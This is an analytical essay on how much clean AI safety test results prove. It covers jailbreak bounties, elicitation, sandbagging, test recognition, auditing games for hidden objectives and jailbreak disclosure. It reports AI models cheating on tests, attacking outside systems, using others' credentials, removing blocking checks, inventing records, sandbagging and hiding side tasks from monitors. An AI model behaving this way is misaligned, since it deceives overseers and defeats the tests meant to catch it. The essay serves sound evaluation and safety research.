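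A narrow jailbreak can also be the first step towards a universal one. The institute's testers started with single questions and extended the same approach to longer tasks. A report of a narrow jailbreak is a reason to worry somewhat more that a universal one will follow, even though the earlier claim is still true.

The finding of "no universal jailbreak" always left open the possibility that someone could get some forbidden material out of Fable 5. Anthropic had also said in the launch post that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. The episode suggests that people are more likely to repeat the number of hours than such caveats. Anthropic and its partners are now drafting a jailbreak severity scale, which may help people distinguish minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

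### A break in every system the UK institute tested

The UK AI Security Institute's record is a better guide to how long skilled people need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. Those jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

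The report compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak and apply it to the first. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects.

This is strong evidence that developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find, but it doesn't show that all systems improve fortyfold every six months. The institute found that recent systems from different companies varied widely in how hard they were to break, and that the same system was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into their defences.

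Later results confirm that progress has been uneven. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, about a week after Fable 5's return. Before the launch, four private red-teaming organisations tested the model's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks at first, and on none after further fixes.

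The UK institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks, such as developing exploits, with little apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before the launch, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks. Later that month, FAR.AI ran 1,500 automated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and found none. The two results are compatible, partly because FAR.AI tested a repaired system with attacks that didn't adapt to it.

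OpenAI gave the institute's testers help that ordinary attackers lack: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate reports of what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would presumably need longer. The institute's results therefore don't show that Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6. The institute itself warned against using its time on Fable 5 to measure relative robustness, because the tests were short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

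These results also show that an hour of testing is not a consistent measure of effort. If the bounty's participants had found jailbreaks at the rate of one every seven hours, 1,000 hours would have produced about 140. Either Fable 5's safeguards were far stronger than those the institute had broken, or the participants were much less effective than its experts, and probably both are true. The total of 1,000 hours can't show how much each contributed.

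The institute's experts have broken every earlier system they tested, so before seeing any results, a buyer should think it very likely that a new system also has a universal jailbreak. If a bounty turns up none, that is mainly evidence of how hard the jailbreak is to find.

### Is a clean result a minimum cost of attack?

Many developers now describe their safeguards by how much time, effort or money an attacker would need to break them. Anthropic's launch post says the company wants any remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before people use them on a large scale. OpenAI also accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and wants finding them to take attackers a lot of time and effort. On this view, 1,000 clean hours of testing set a minimum on the time and effort needed to break a system, but don't show that it is unbreakable.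 FAR.AI's estimate of over $14,000 for random automated attacks uses the same reasoning.

This reading fits what the testers measured better than "nobody can break it" does. It also helps a developer decide which attackers to worry about. A bored teenager is unlikely to spend several hundred hours on a jailbreak, but a government or a criminal group could easily pay for them.

But the word "minimum" is too strong. Under the constant-rate model, 1,000 clean hours rule out an average waiting time below 333 hours, not below 1,000. At $60 an hour, the cost of a professional penetration tester in the study by Lin and colleagues, 333 hours would cost about $20,000. Like FAR.AI's figure, this is an average, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If breaks came once every 333 hours on average, 100 attackers working ten hours each would have a 95% chance of at least one success between them.

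The estimate also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. A more skilled attacker, or one who can automate the work, may need far fewer hours. An attacker who has to avoid detection may need more, because a company can ban accounts that keep setting off its classifiers, and bounty participants don't have to worry about being banned.

The more serious problem is that an attacker may not have to discover a jailbreak themselves. If it costs $20,000 to find a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it, the average cost is $20 each, and those who copy it from a forum pay almost nothing. The harm depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. Two systems with the same clean result could therefore carry very different risks if one developer responds within hours and the other takes weeks. Developers of models that anyone can download can't fix the copies people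 already have, so a high cost of discovery protects those models much less.

A test that ends in a break gives a more direct estimate of the effort needed to break a system than a clean test does. In Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers demo, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total and found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to the four who passed every level. The UK institute's figures of ten minutes and seven hours are also times to a successful break. Developers who want to report this effort could let experts continue until they succeed, then publish how long it took and what access the experts had.

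In the system card, Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a prediction that such a test could check. The UK institute's first results were roughly consistent with this for long tasks, where attacks still only partly worked after about two days, but not for single questions, where the safeguards lasted a few hours.

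## Whether the testers drew out what the model can do

Breaking a model's safeguards matters most if the model can do something dangerous, so developers also run capability tests. They might ask a model to break into a practice network or plan a laboratory experiment, and they use the results to decide how strong the safeguards must be. A clean result here means that the model failed at the task. If the model was actually capable of it, the developer may release the model with too little protection.

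### Three reasons for a failure

The simplest reason a model fails a task in testing is that it can't do it. But it may have the ability and need a clearer prompt, more time or a tool that the testers didn't provide. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got it to do and what more effort or skill on their part would have achieved. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability on a test that gave it everything it needed, which researchers call sandbagging.

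Testers may see much the same wrong answer in all three cases. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, half can carry out a certain cyberattack, but ten of those 50 fail because the testers' software is poor, and five sandbag. The testers see 65 failures, 15 of which (23%) come from models that can carry out the attack. If better software brought out the ability in all ten, the testers would see 55 failures, of which only five (9%) would be misleading. Further improvements to the software might not help with the five that sandbag.

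Penetration testers often have an elicitation gap too, for example when they lack an account that would let them reach part of a website. But they seldom meet anything like sandbagging, because a website's code normally treats a tester's input the same way as a criminal's. Exceptions include diesel cars that Volkswagen sold with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and some malicious programs that stay inactive on a researcher's computer. In those cases somebody wrote a rule for recognising a test, and a tester who reads the code can look for it. A language model could recognise a test without such a rule, because it receives a description of its situation with each task and may have learned from its training data what a test looks like.

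A model can sandbag without planning to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that developers could cause it by accident. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, as Shone and Dunlap found for most unlearning methods. Training a model to stop refusing requests may remove only the open refusals, so that it gives poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also deliberately train a model to fail safety tests.

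### How large the elicitation gap can be

Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, gave an early estimate of how much testers could miss. They reviewed ways of improving a model after training, such as better prompts and access to tools, and estimated how much more training computation each improvement was worth. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Testers who left out a method worth a fivefold increase were in effect testing a model trained with a fifth of the computation. The models in that review are long out of date, but the gap between what testers see and what a model can do still has the same sources.

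*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised an OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. Many current models reason step by step without being asked, so the phrase now adds little, but developers still have trouble getting models to show their full ability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a 2026 review of Anthropic's system card, thezvi describes a test of whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited" on this test, enough to reduce its confidence in the results, and had no other test to use.

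The software around a model, called a scaffold, can matter as much as the prompt. It lets the model use tools and divide a long job into parts. The UK AI Security Institute used a public set of software engineering problems to compare leading models in a simple scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the strongest new model in a simple scaffold hadn't matched the previous generation's best agent. A tester who used only a simple scaffold could have underestimated current abilities by more than a generation of models.

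The gap was narrower in the institute's most recent tests, published in December 2025. The institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the problems have become too easy to show a difference, or scaffold developers hadn't yet caught up with the newest models. It also acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

The study of a university network by Lin and colleagues suggests that the choice of agent software still mattered in security work in 2025. Someone who had tried only OpenAI's Codex there, and not the team's own agent system, would have thought AI could do much less.

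The tools a model is given can determine whether a test measures the relevant ability at all. In some of its biology tests, the institute gives models web search and specialist software. Models with these tools can find genetic sequences in online databases from only general instructions, although in 2025 they still struggled to assemble the pieces into a complete design. A test without web access would have missed their skill at searching. The institute also tests people working with models. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such a study shows what non-experts can get from a model, but experts may be able to get more.

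More computation can give a model more attempts or more time to reason. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave an openly available model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the automatic checks. The model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, where an intruder can usually tell which attempt worked, than to making a poison, where testing 250 recipes would be slow and dangerous.

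The institute usually repeats each task ten times per model. If a model succeeds on average once in 100 attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, but 250 attempts will include at least one success about 92% of the time. Whether a success rate of 1 in 100 matters depends on the resources an attacker needs for each attempt and whether anyone notices the failures.

Extra reasoning doesn't always raise a model's score, so testers who want to know the most it can do have to try several reasoning settings. Thezvi describes the SHADE-Arena test, which gives a model a harmful side task alongside its main job. When earlier Claude models had more room to reason, they tended to mention the side task in their reasoning and so gave themselves away. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this.

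Further training can draw out abilities that prompting does not. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested this on password-locked models, which they trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Because the password restored full performance, the researchers knew exactly which abilities were hidden. Training on a few good examples often restored a hidden ability without the password, and training on one hidden ability could also restore others.

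Davidson and colleagues found that such training typically cost less than 1% as much as training the original model. Anyone who downloads a model can do it, so testers of a downloadable model need to do it too. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's website may be limited to prompts and outside tools. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on what the attacker in question could do that the testers did not.

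### Would testers notice a model that held back?

The AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. This lack of evidence is itself a clean result, and its value depends on how likely the institute was to notice such sandbagging.

Thezvi reports that, to look for sandbagging in its capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from several versions of Opus 4.6 for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic accepts that a model might sometimes hold back without mentioning it in its reasoning, but thinks it unlikely that a model would do so regularly and never mention it. Thezvi objects that this assumption could fail just when the danger becomes serious.

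If the checking model flagged none of 1,000 sampled transcripts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of all transcripts it would flag. That bound would not cover sandbagging that looks like an honest mistake, because a model that wrote plausible wrong answers could pass all 1,000 checks.

Asking a model whether it tried its best isn't a reliable check either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes a related problem that the institute found in 2026 while testing models' hacking ability. The models had to find a hidden piece of text without breaking certain rules. The institute ran five models 475 times each, and the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the web for answers or attacked systems outside the test. When the institute asked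 them afterwards, they acknowledged less than half the time that the cheating was wrong, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable. Testers trying to catch either one by asking the model or reading its reasoning face the same difficulty. The institute relies on human reviewers to check its published results, and says that no model has yet cheated without them noticing.

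One of the institute's tests was impossible to solve because its staff had set it up incorrectly. A model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. If it had given up, testers who didn't know about the mistake might have recorded that it lacked the ability. Testers can avoid this error by first having a person, or a model known to be capable, complete each task.

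### When a model recognises a test

Recognising a test is different from sandbagging. A model that notices a situation is artificial may still do its best, or it may behave more cautiously than it would in normal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, written after the release of GPT-6.2, warns that recognition can make tests overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave.

In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This was surprising, since people usually worry that models will behave well only while testers are watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. A model that thinks the testers want to see whether it can finish a difficult job, for example, might treat a warning as an obstacle. The tests were still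 useful, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

Making tests more realistic helps, but developers have to keep doing it. OpenAI reports that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even its replays of real conversations can look artificial. When a replayed task involves tools, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' replies, using a record of the original session. An inconsistent reply can show the model being tested that the session is simulated.

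Running more tests may not help much if a single clue can reveal to the model that it is being tested in all of them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the whole exercise and behave well throughout. It would then have at least a 30% chance of passing, however many prompts the testers sent. If a safe model always passed, a clean result would be at least 0.3 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Someone who started from even odds would therefore still put the chance that the model was unsafe at 23% or more. Kaur makes the same point more generally, arguing that when a model adopts a single strategy after recognising a test, combining several tests can't provide more information than that strategy allows.

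OpenAI also uses auditor agents to find behaviour that fixed tests miss. These AI systems change the task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user, but OpenAI doesn't say how many failures they miss.

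### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If a developer argues that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the argument depends heavily on elicitation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes such an argument. It considers whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned, meaning that they act on goals their developers did not intend. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic could limit the damage.

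Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would probably have indicated a low risk even when the risk was higher, their favourable result is weak evidence.

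Limited ability is a convenient basis for such an argument because, if a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters much less whether testers have judged its motives correctly. But the tests of its ability must then be right, and a model that hid its abilities would undermine the part of the argument METR found most convincing. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

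METR had raised both issues before. It agreed with an earlier Anthropic report partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with Anthropic mainly about test recognition, which it thought might weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment (METR, 2026).

Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without taking new measurements, and describe it as relatively lightweight. After reading material that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

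### Planting flaws to test the testers

Testers can use positive controls, such as Grok and Gemini in FAR.AI's tests, to measure how often they miss a flaw. Programmers can create their own controls by planting bugs in a program, which they call fault seeding.

Suppose a colleague plants 20 bugs in a program without telling the testers where they are. The testers find 12 of them, or 60%, and no real bugs. If they would also have found 60% of comparable real bugs, and they never report a bug that isn't there, then finding no real bugs multiplies the odds that any particular bug of that kind exists by 0.4. Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance at 0.4/1.4, or 29%.

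Twenty bugs is a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the multiplier could reasonably be anything from 0.19 to 0.64. Starting from even odds, the chance that the real bug was there would then be between 16% and 39%. Even so, the owner now has a rough measurement of the detection rate, which most test reports don't provide.

The same result is stronger evidence against many bugs than against one. If the program had three comparable bugs and the testers had an independent 60% chance of finding each, they would miss all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If they instead found six real bugs, that rate would suggest about ten in total, with about four still unfound.

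The word "comparable" is important, because an average can hide large differences between kinds of bug. The 12 successes might break down like this:

| Kind of planted bug | Planted | Found | Multiplier for the odds of a similar real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe database commands | 10 | 10 | Close to 0 |
| Mistakes in the shop's own rules | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
| All planted bugs | 20 | 12 | 0.4 |

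The testers' result is good evidence that the program has no unsafe database commands, although ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. It is poor evidence about mistakes such as letting a discount coupon be used repeatedly. The scanners that Doupé and colleagues tested had similarly uneven results.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have begun to do the same with language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an unwanted goal in a model and asked other researchers to find it.

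Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents that described flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit others from the documents, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. This suggested that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models as well as a few odd habits.

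Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not find it.

This is some evidence that access matters, so a clean report from outsiders who can only talk to a model deserves less trust. But three successes out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The teams also all studied the same model, so the result covers only one hidden objective. The invented documents may have made the task easier, because a team that searched the training data could find written descriptions of the flaws the model was exploiting. An objective that arose naturally might leave no such documents.

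All four teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective, so the exercise couldn't show how often they would have reported one in a model that had none.

### The auditing games for sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, from FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK institute, ran games in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Some models were password-locked to do badly on at least one test, and the others were harmless. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

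Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on one test when it received the password, so everyone could be sure afterwards that it had been holding back. The harmless models had to score no more than five points below the model they came from. The teams played a practice game with simple models, then a harder one in two stages.

| Stage | Main methods | Time allowed | Result |
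|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game | Reading answers, changing prompts | 40 person-hours | The methods mostly worked, but missed one sandbagger |
| Main game, stage one | The same, plus probes of the model's internals | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Main game, stage two | Further training | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In stage one of the main game, the only model the blue team cleared was a sandbagger. It caught the other sandbagger but wrongly accused all three harmless models. Random guessing would have scored better on average.

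The red team's most effective method was to train its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. These models were harder to catch than those trained from an instruction to do badly, because their mistakes looked like those of an honest but less able model. Reading more transcripts didn't solve this problem, which is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's check of 1,000 transcripts.

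The probes, simple statistical detectors for signs of deception, were more promising. They correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but double negatives set them off in harmless models too. The blue team had trouble checking whether the probes were working, so it didn't know how far to trust them.

In stage two, the blue team could train the models on up to sixteen correct test answers written by a stronger model. A single answer was enough to restore every sandbagger's full performance. The training exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but it sometimes also improved harmless models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

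That last problem matters less to someone who wants to know what a model can do. If a model scores 30% before training on one example and 60% afterwards, the higher score is the better guide to its ability, whether it had been sandbagging or had misunderstood the task. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any possible sandbagging, even though they can't yet detect it reliably.

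The remedy worked only when the training examples came from the same test. Training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging didn't help, and neither did training them to stop refusing. Testers therefore need at least one correct answer for each kind of task. Experts could write these answers for many dangerous tasks, but not for tasks that no person or available model can do.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models and a single blue team are too few to give a reliable detection rate. They tried several more methods after the game, and some looked promising, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

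### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

Planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones, because they haven't been through the developers' own checks, which real bugs have usually escaped. If so, the multiplier of 0.4 in the software example is too favourable. If those checks had already removed nearly all the unsafe database commands from the program, most of the remaining real bugs would be mistakes in the shop's rules. The multiplier would then be closer to 0.8, and someone who started from even odds would still put the chance of a bug at about 44%.

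People can also plant only the flaws they can think of, and testers often know the same ones. Nobody would have planted a SQL injection flaw before someone had described that kind of attack. Testers in an exercise may also try harder because they know there is probably something to find, whereas a team in routine testing that has found nothing for a week may reasonably decide to stop.

Password-locked models are also imperfect stand-ins for real sandbagging because they learn one fairly simple rule, which training on a single example may be enough to override. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbagged because of its own goals, or because it reasoned its way to doing so, might resist being trained out of it.

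Other differences make planted flaws harder to find. The red team in the auditing games was trying to win, and it directly trained its models to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about underperforming in text the blue team could read. A model that had to work out when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning. The games probably imitate a dishonest developer fairly well, but they are a less certain guide to sandbagging that arises by accident.

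Testers can make their positive controls more realistic by using real past failures instead of planted ones. For example, a company could take an earlier model whose failures came to light only after its release, give it to a new team that doesn't know about them, and count how many the team finds in its usual time and with its usual access. OpenAI already has some of the material for such a comparison, because its auditor agents find failures that its fixed tests missed. The comparison would still exclude failures that nobody has ever found, so even this detection rate would probably be too high.

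## Which system a clean result covers, and for how long

Even a team with a well-measured detection rate has tested only one version of a system, set up in one way, on certain dates. Readers of its clean report want to know about the system they will use next month, which may be different.

### Scope and date in software testing

Include Security calls a penetration-test report "a snapshot in time". The report may list a flaw in a feature that developers had just added to a test copy, and they may fix the flaw before any customer sees the feature. Developers also sometimes install new code while the testers are working, so one report covers parts of two versions. Auditors need the report to give the scope, methods, findings and progress of repairs.

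Michel would also ask whether the testers attacked the live system or a copy, whether it was handling data at the time, and whether the client had ruled out any kind of attack. Penetration testers often tell stories of clients who can't understand how testers with a wider scope later broke into their accredited system. The first test may have been accurate about the smaller system it covered.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) limits how long businesses that handle payment cards can rely on a penetration test result. They must have a test at least once every twelve months and after any significant change, such as adding software to the systems that handle card data or changing how that data is stored. If the testers find an exploitable flaw, the business must repair it and have the test repeated to confirm the repair.

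Scheduling tests by calendar alone would not be enough. Suppose a clean result has cut the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 9%, and each significant change has an independent 5% chance of introducing a new one. After ten changes without a test, the chance of a serious flaw is back up to 46%. A company that made one such change a week would lose nearly all the benefit of its annual test in ten weeks.

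The annual test is still useful for a program that hasn't changed, because people keep discovering new kinds of flaw and new flaws in widely used components.

Testers of conventional software can often limit a retest to what has changed. If the imaginary shop adds a page for gift vouchers, its programmers can list every line they altered, and the testers can focus on those lines and the code that depends on them. The old report remains good evidence about the rest of the code.

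### What can change in an AI system

Developers who train a language model further have no such list, because training can slightly alter billions of connection strengths, or weights, at once. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that even a little further training can undo a model's safety training. Other changes don't alter the weights but still affect what a clean result covers.

| What changes | What the old result may no longer cover |
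|---|---|
| Weights | Any refusal, since nobody can tell which ones the training affected |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Requests that the new instructions make the model more willing to answer |
| Filters | Attacks that only the old filters blocked |
| Connected tools | Harmful actions, and instructions hidden in what the tools bring in |
| Languages and media | Requests in any newly supported form |
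| Publicly known attacks | Attacks published since the test, even if the system is the same |

Outside testers often start before a model is finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. A clean result for an early checkpoint is evidence about the released model only if later training didn't weaken the relevant behaviour, so a report needs to identify which copy each test used.

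METR (2026) did this in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

Filters are easier to change than weights, and a developer can replace them without giving the model a new name. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 before restoring the model in July 2026, so the testing before launch covered a system that customers no longer use. Since the new classifier blocks more, the earlier result is probably still a fair guide. It would be a worse guide if Anthropic later relaxed the filters to block fewer harmless requests.

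If a developer connects a new tool, testers can check the ordinary software that limits what the tool can do. If the weights change, treating the model as a new system is safest. A quick rerun of the old test can at least catch a large rise in failures. By the rule of three, rerunning 300 of the original prompts would probably reveal a rise in the failure rate to 1%, but not to 0.01%.

### What a useful clean report states

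A reader can estimate what a clean result is worth only if the report contains the necessary facts. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each kind of harm and each model. The fields include the exact number of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, how many answers the testers sampled per prompt, and how strongly results from similar prompts are correlated. They also include the test's detection rate on a model known to be unsafe, its success rate against an acceptable model, and the strongest claim the results support.

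Kaur's belief that developers already have all the data they need to fill in the template seems too optimistic. Developers know how many prompts they sent, but they may never have run the same test on an unsafe model, and Kaur accepts that the rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate. An upper limit on that rate would be enough, because it gives a cautious estimate of how well the test distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones.

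The template also lacks separate fields for the date, the model version, the testers' access and the judge's error rate. The table adds these fields in an invented report on whether a model will write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords.

| What the report states | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Release 4.2 with its usual system prompt and filters and no tools, March 2–6, 2026 |
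| Threat | A criminal with no special knowledge of AI |
| Access | An ordinary chat account |
| Effort | One tester for 30 hours |
| Trials | 520 English requests from 52 templates, each sent once; estimated correlation within a template of 0.1 |
| Judge | A language model that caught 90 of 100 harmful answers in a separate check |
| Positive control | The same requests drew nine flagged answers from an older version with a known weakness |
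| Not tried | Images, other languages, conversations of several messages, attacks that adapt to replies |

Many developers would sum up this test as "no harmful outputs were observed". That summary omits the number of requests (520) and the version of the model tested.

The numbers in the table support a more exact claim. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as roughly 274 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate of flagged answers is then about 1.1%. Since the judge misses one harmful answer in ten, the limit on harmful answers is about 1.2%. The developer could therefore write:

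*In March 2026, we sent release 4.2 a set of 520 English requests for phishing emails through an ordinary chat account, and our judge flagged none of the answers. Allowing for similar prompts and the judge's errors, the 95% upper limit on harmful answers to requests like these is roughly 1 in 80. We did not test images, other languages, longer conversations or adaptive attacks.*

With the positive control, the clean result is also good evidence that release 4.2 doesn't have the older version's weakness to the same degree. If it did, it would have had less than a 1% chance of a clean run, even after the allowance for similar prompts.

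A developer can publish the broad categories of what the testers didn't try and show the details to an auditor. A detailed public list could help attackers, but they would probably think of the broad categories, such as using pictures or another language, without a report.

Kaur also wants developers to register the harms they will test for, the sampling method and the decision criteria before testing. Otherwise a developer could test for ten kinds of harm, find failures in three and report only the other seven. Each of the seven clean results could be accurate, but the report would mislead readers about the model.

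In a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information about similar prompts that readers need to interpret such figures. The review doesn't cover any 2026 system cards, some of which contain much more detail. Still, for years most developers didn't publish their failure and trial counts, though they must have had them.

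### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

A report of "no serious jailbreak" depends on who decides what is serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave examine this problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Developers usually grade the jailbreaks submitted to them, often by rules they don't publish. They have a reason to grade them as minor, because they like to announce that outside testers failed to break a model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical and biological jailbreaks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so a participant who disagrees with a grade can't dispute it publicly. Gleave has an interest in the matter as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

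Software security has a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10 by factors such as how hard they are to exploit and how much damage they could do. Anthropic and its partners followed that example in the jailbreak severity scale they were drafting after the Fable 5 episode. By August 2026 they had published it as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework.

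The scale mainly improves disclosure. If two companies use it in the same way, "no severe jailbreak" will mean the same thing in both their reports. It doesn't make testers more likely to find a jailbreak, and it covers only cybersecurity. A clean result could be stronger evidence if the scale stopped developers from grading serious jailbreaks as minor, but someone independent would have to check the grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose allowing appeals to an outside expert and publishing how often companies overrule the expert.

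They also describe a change that could make a lack of reports more informative. Anthropic now accepts cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets people publish their findings after agreeing on the timing. By contrast, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply. If a company has no working way to receive jailbreaks, a lack of announced ones is almost no evidence that its models are secure.

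Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to collect jailbreaks, pass them to every affected developer, and publish how many affect each model and how long they take to fix. These figures would help readers judge when an old clean result is out of date. Software security has had a coordination centre of this kind since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre.

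### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with its ranking of leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, version 1.0 of the standard lists a basic set of popular jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that a model's safeguards should withstand. Other developers already use defences against all of them. FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only models that meet the standard.

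A pass is evidence that a model resists the listed attacks, because other leading models failed the same test, but it is little evidence about attacks outside the collection.

A pass may also become weaker evidence over time. Once developers know the test, they can train their models on its techniques, and a model that is weak against other attacks may then pass as easily as a strong one. FAR.AI holds back some attacks, which helps, and plans to raise the standard as attacks improve. A claim that a model meets the standard should therefore include the version number and date, as a penetration-test report does.

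### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers who see only what a developer sends them may not know which tests the developer left out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It hopes to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

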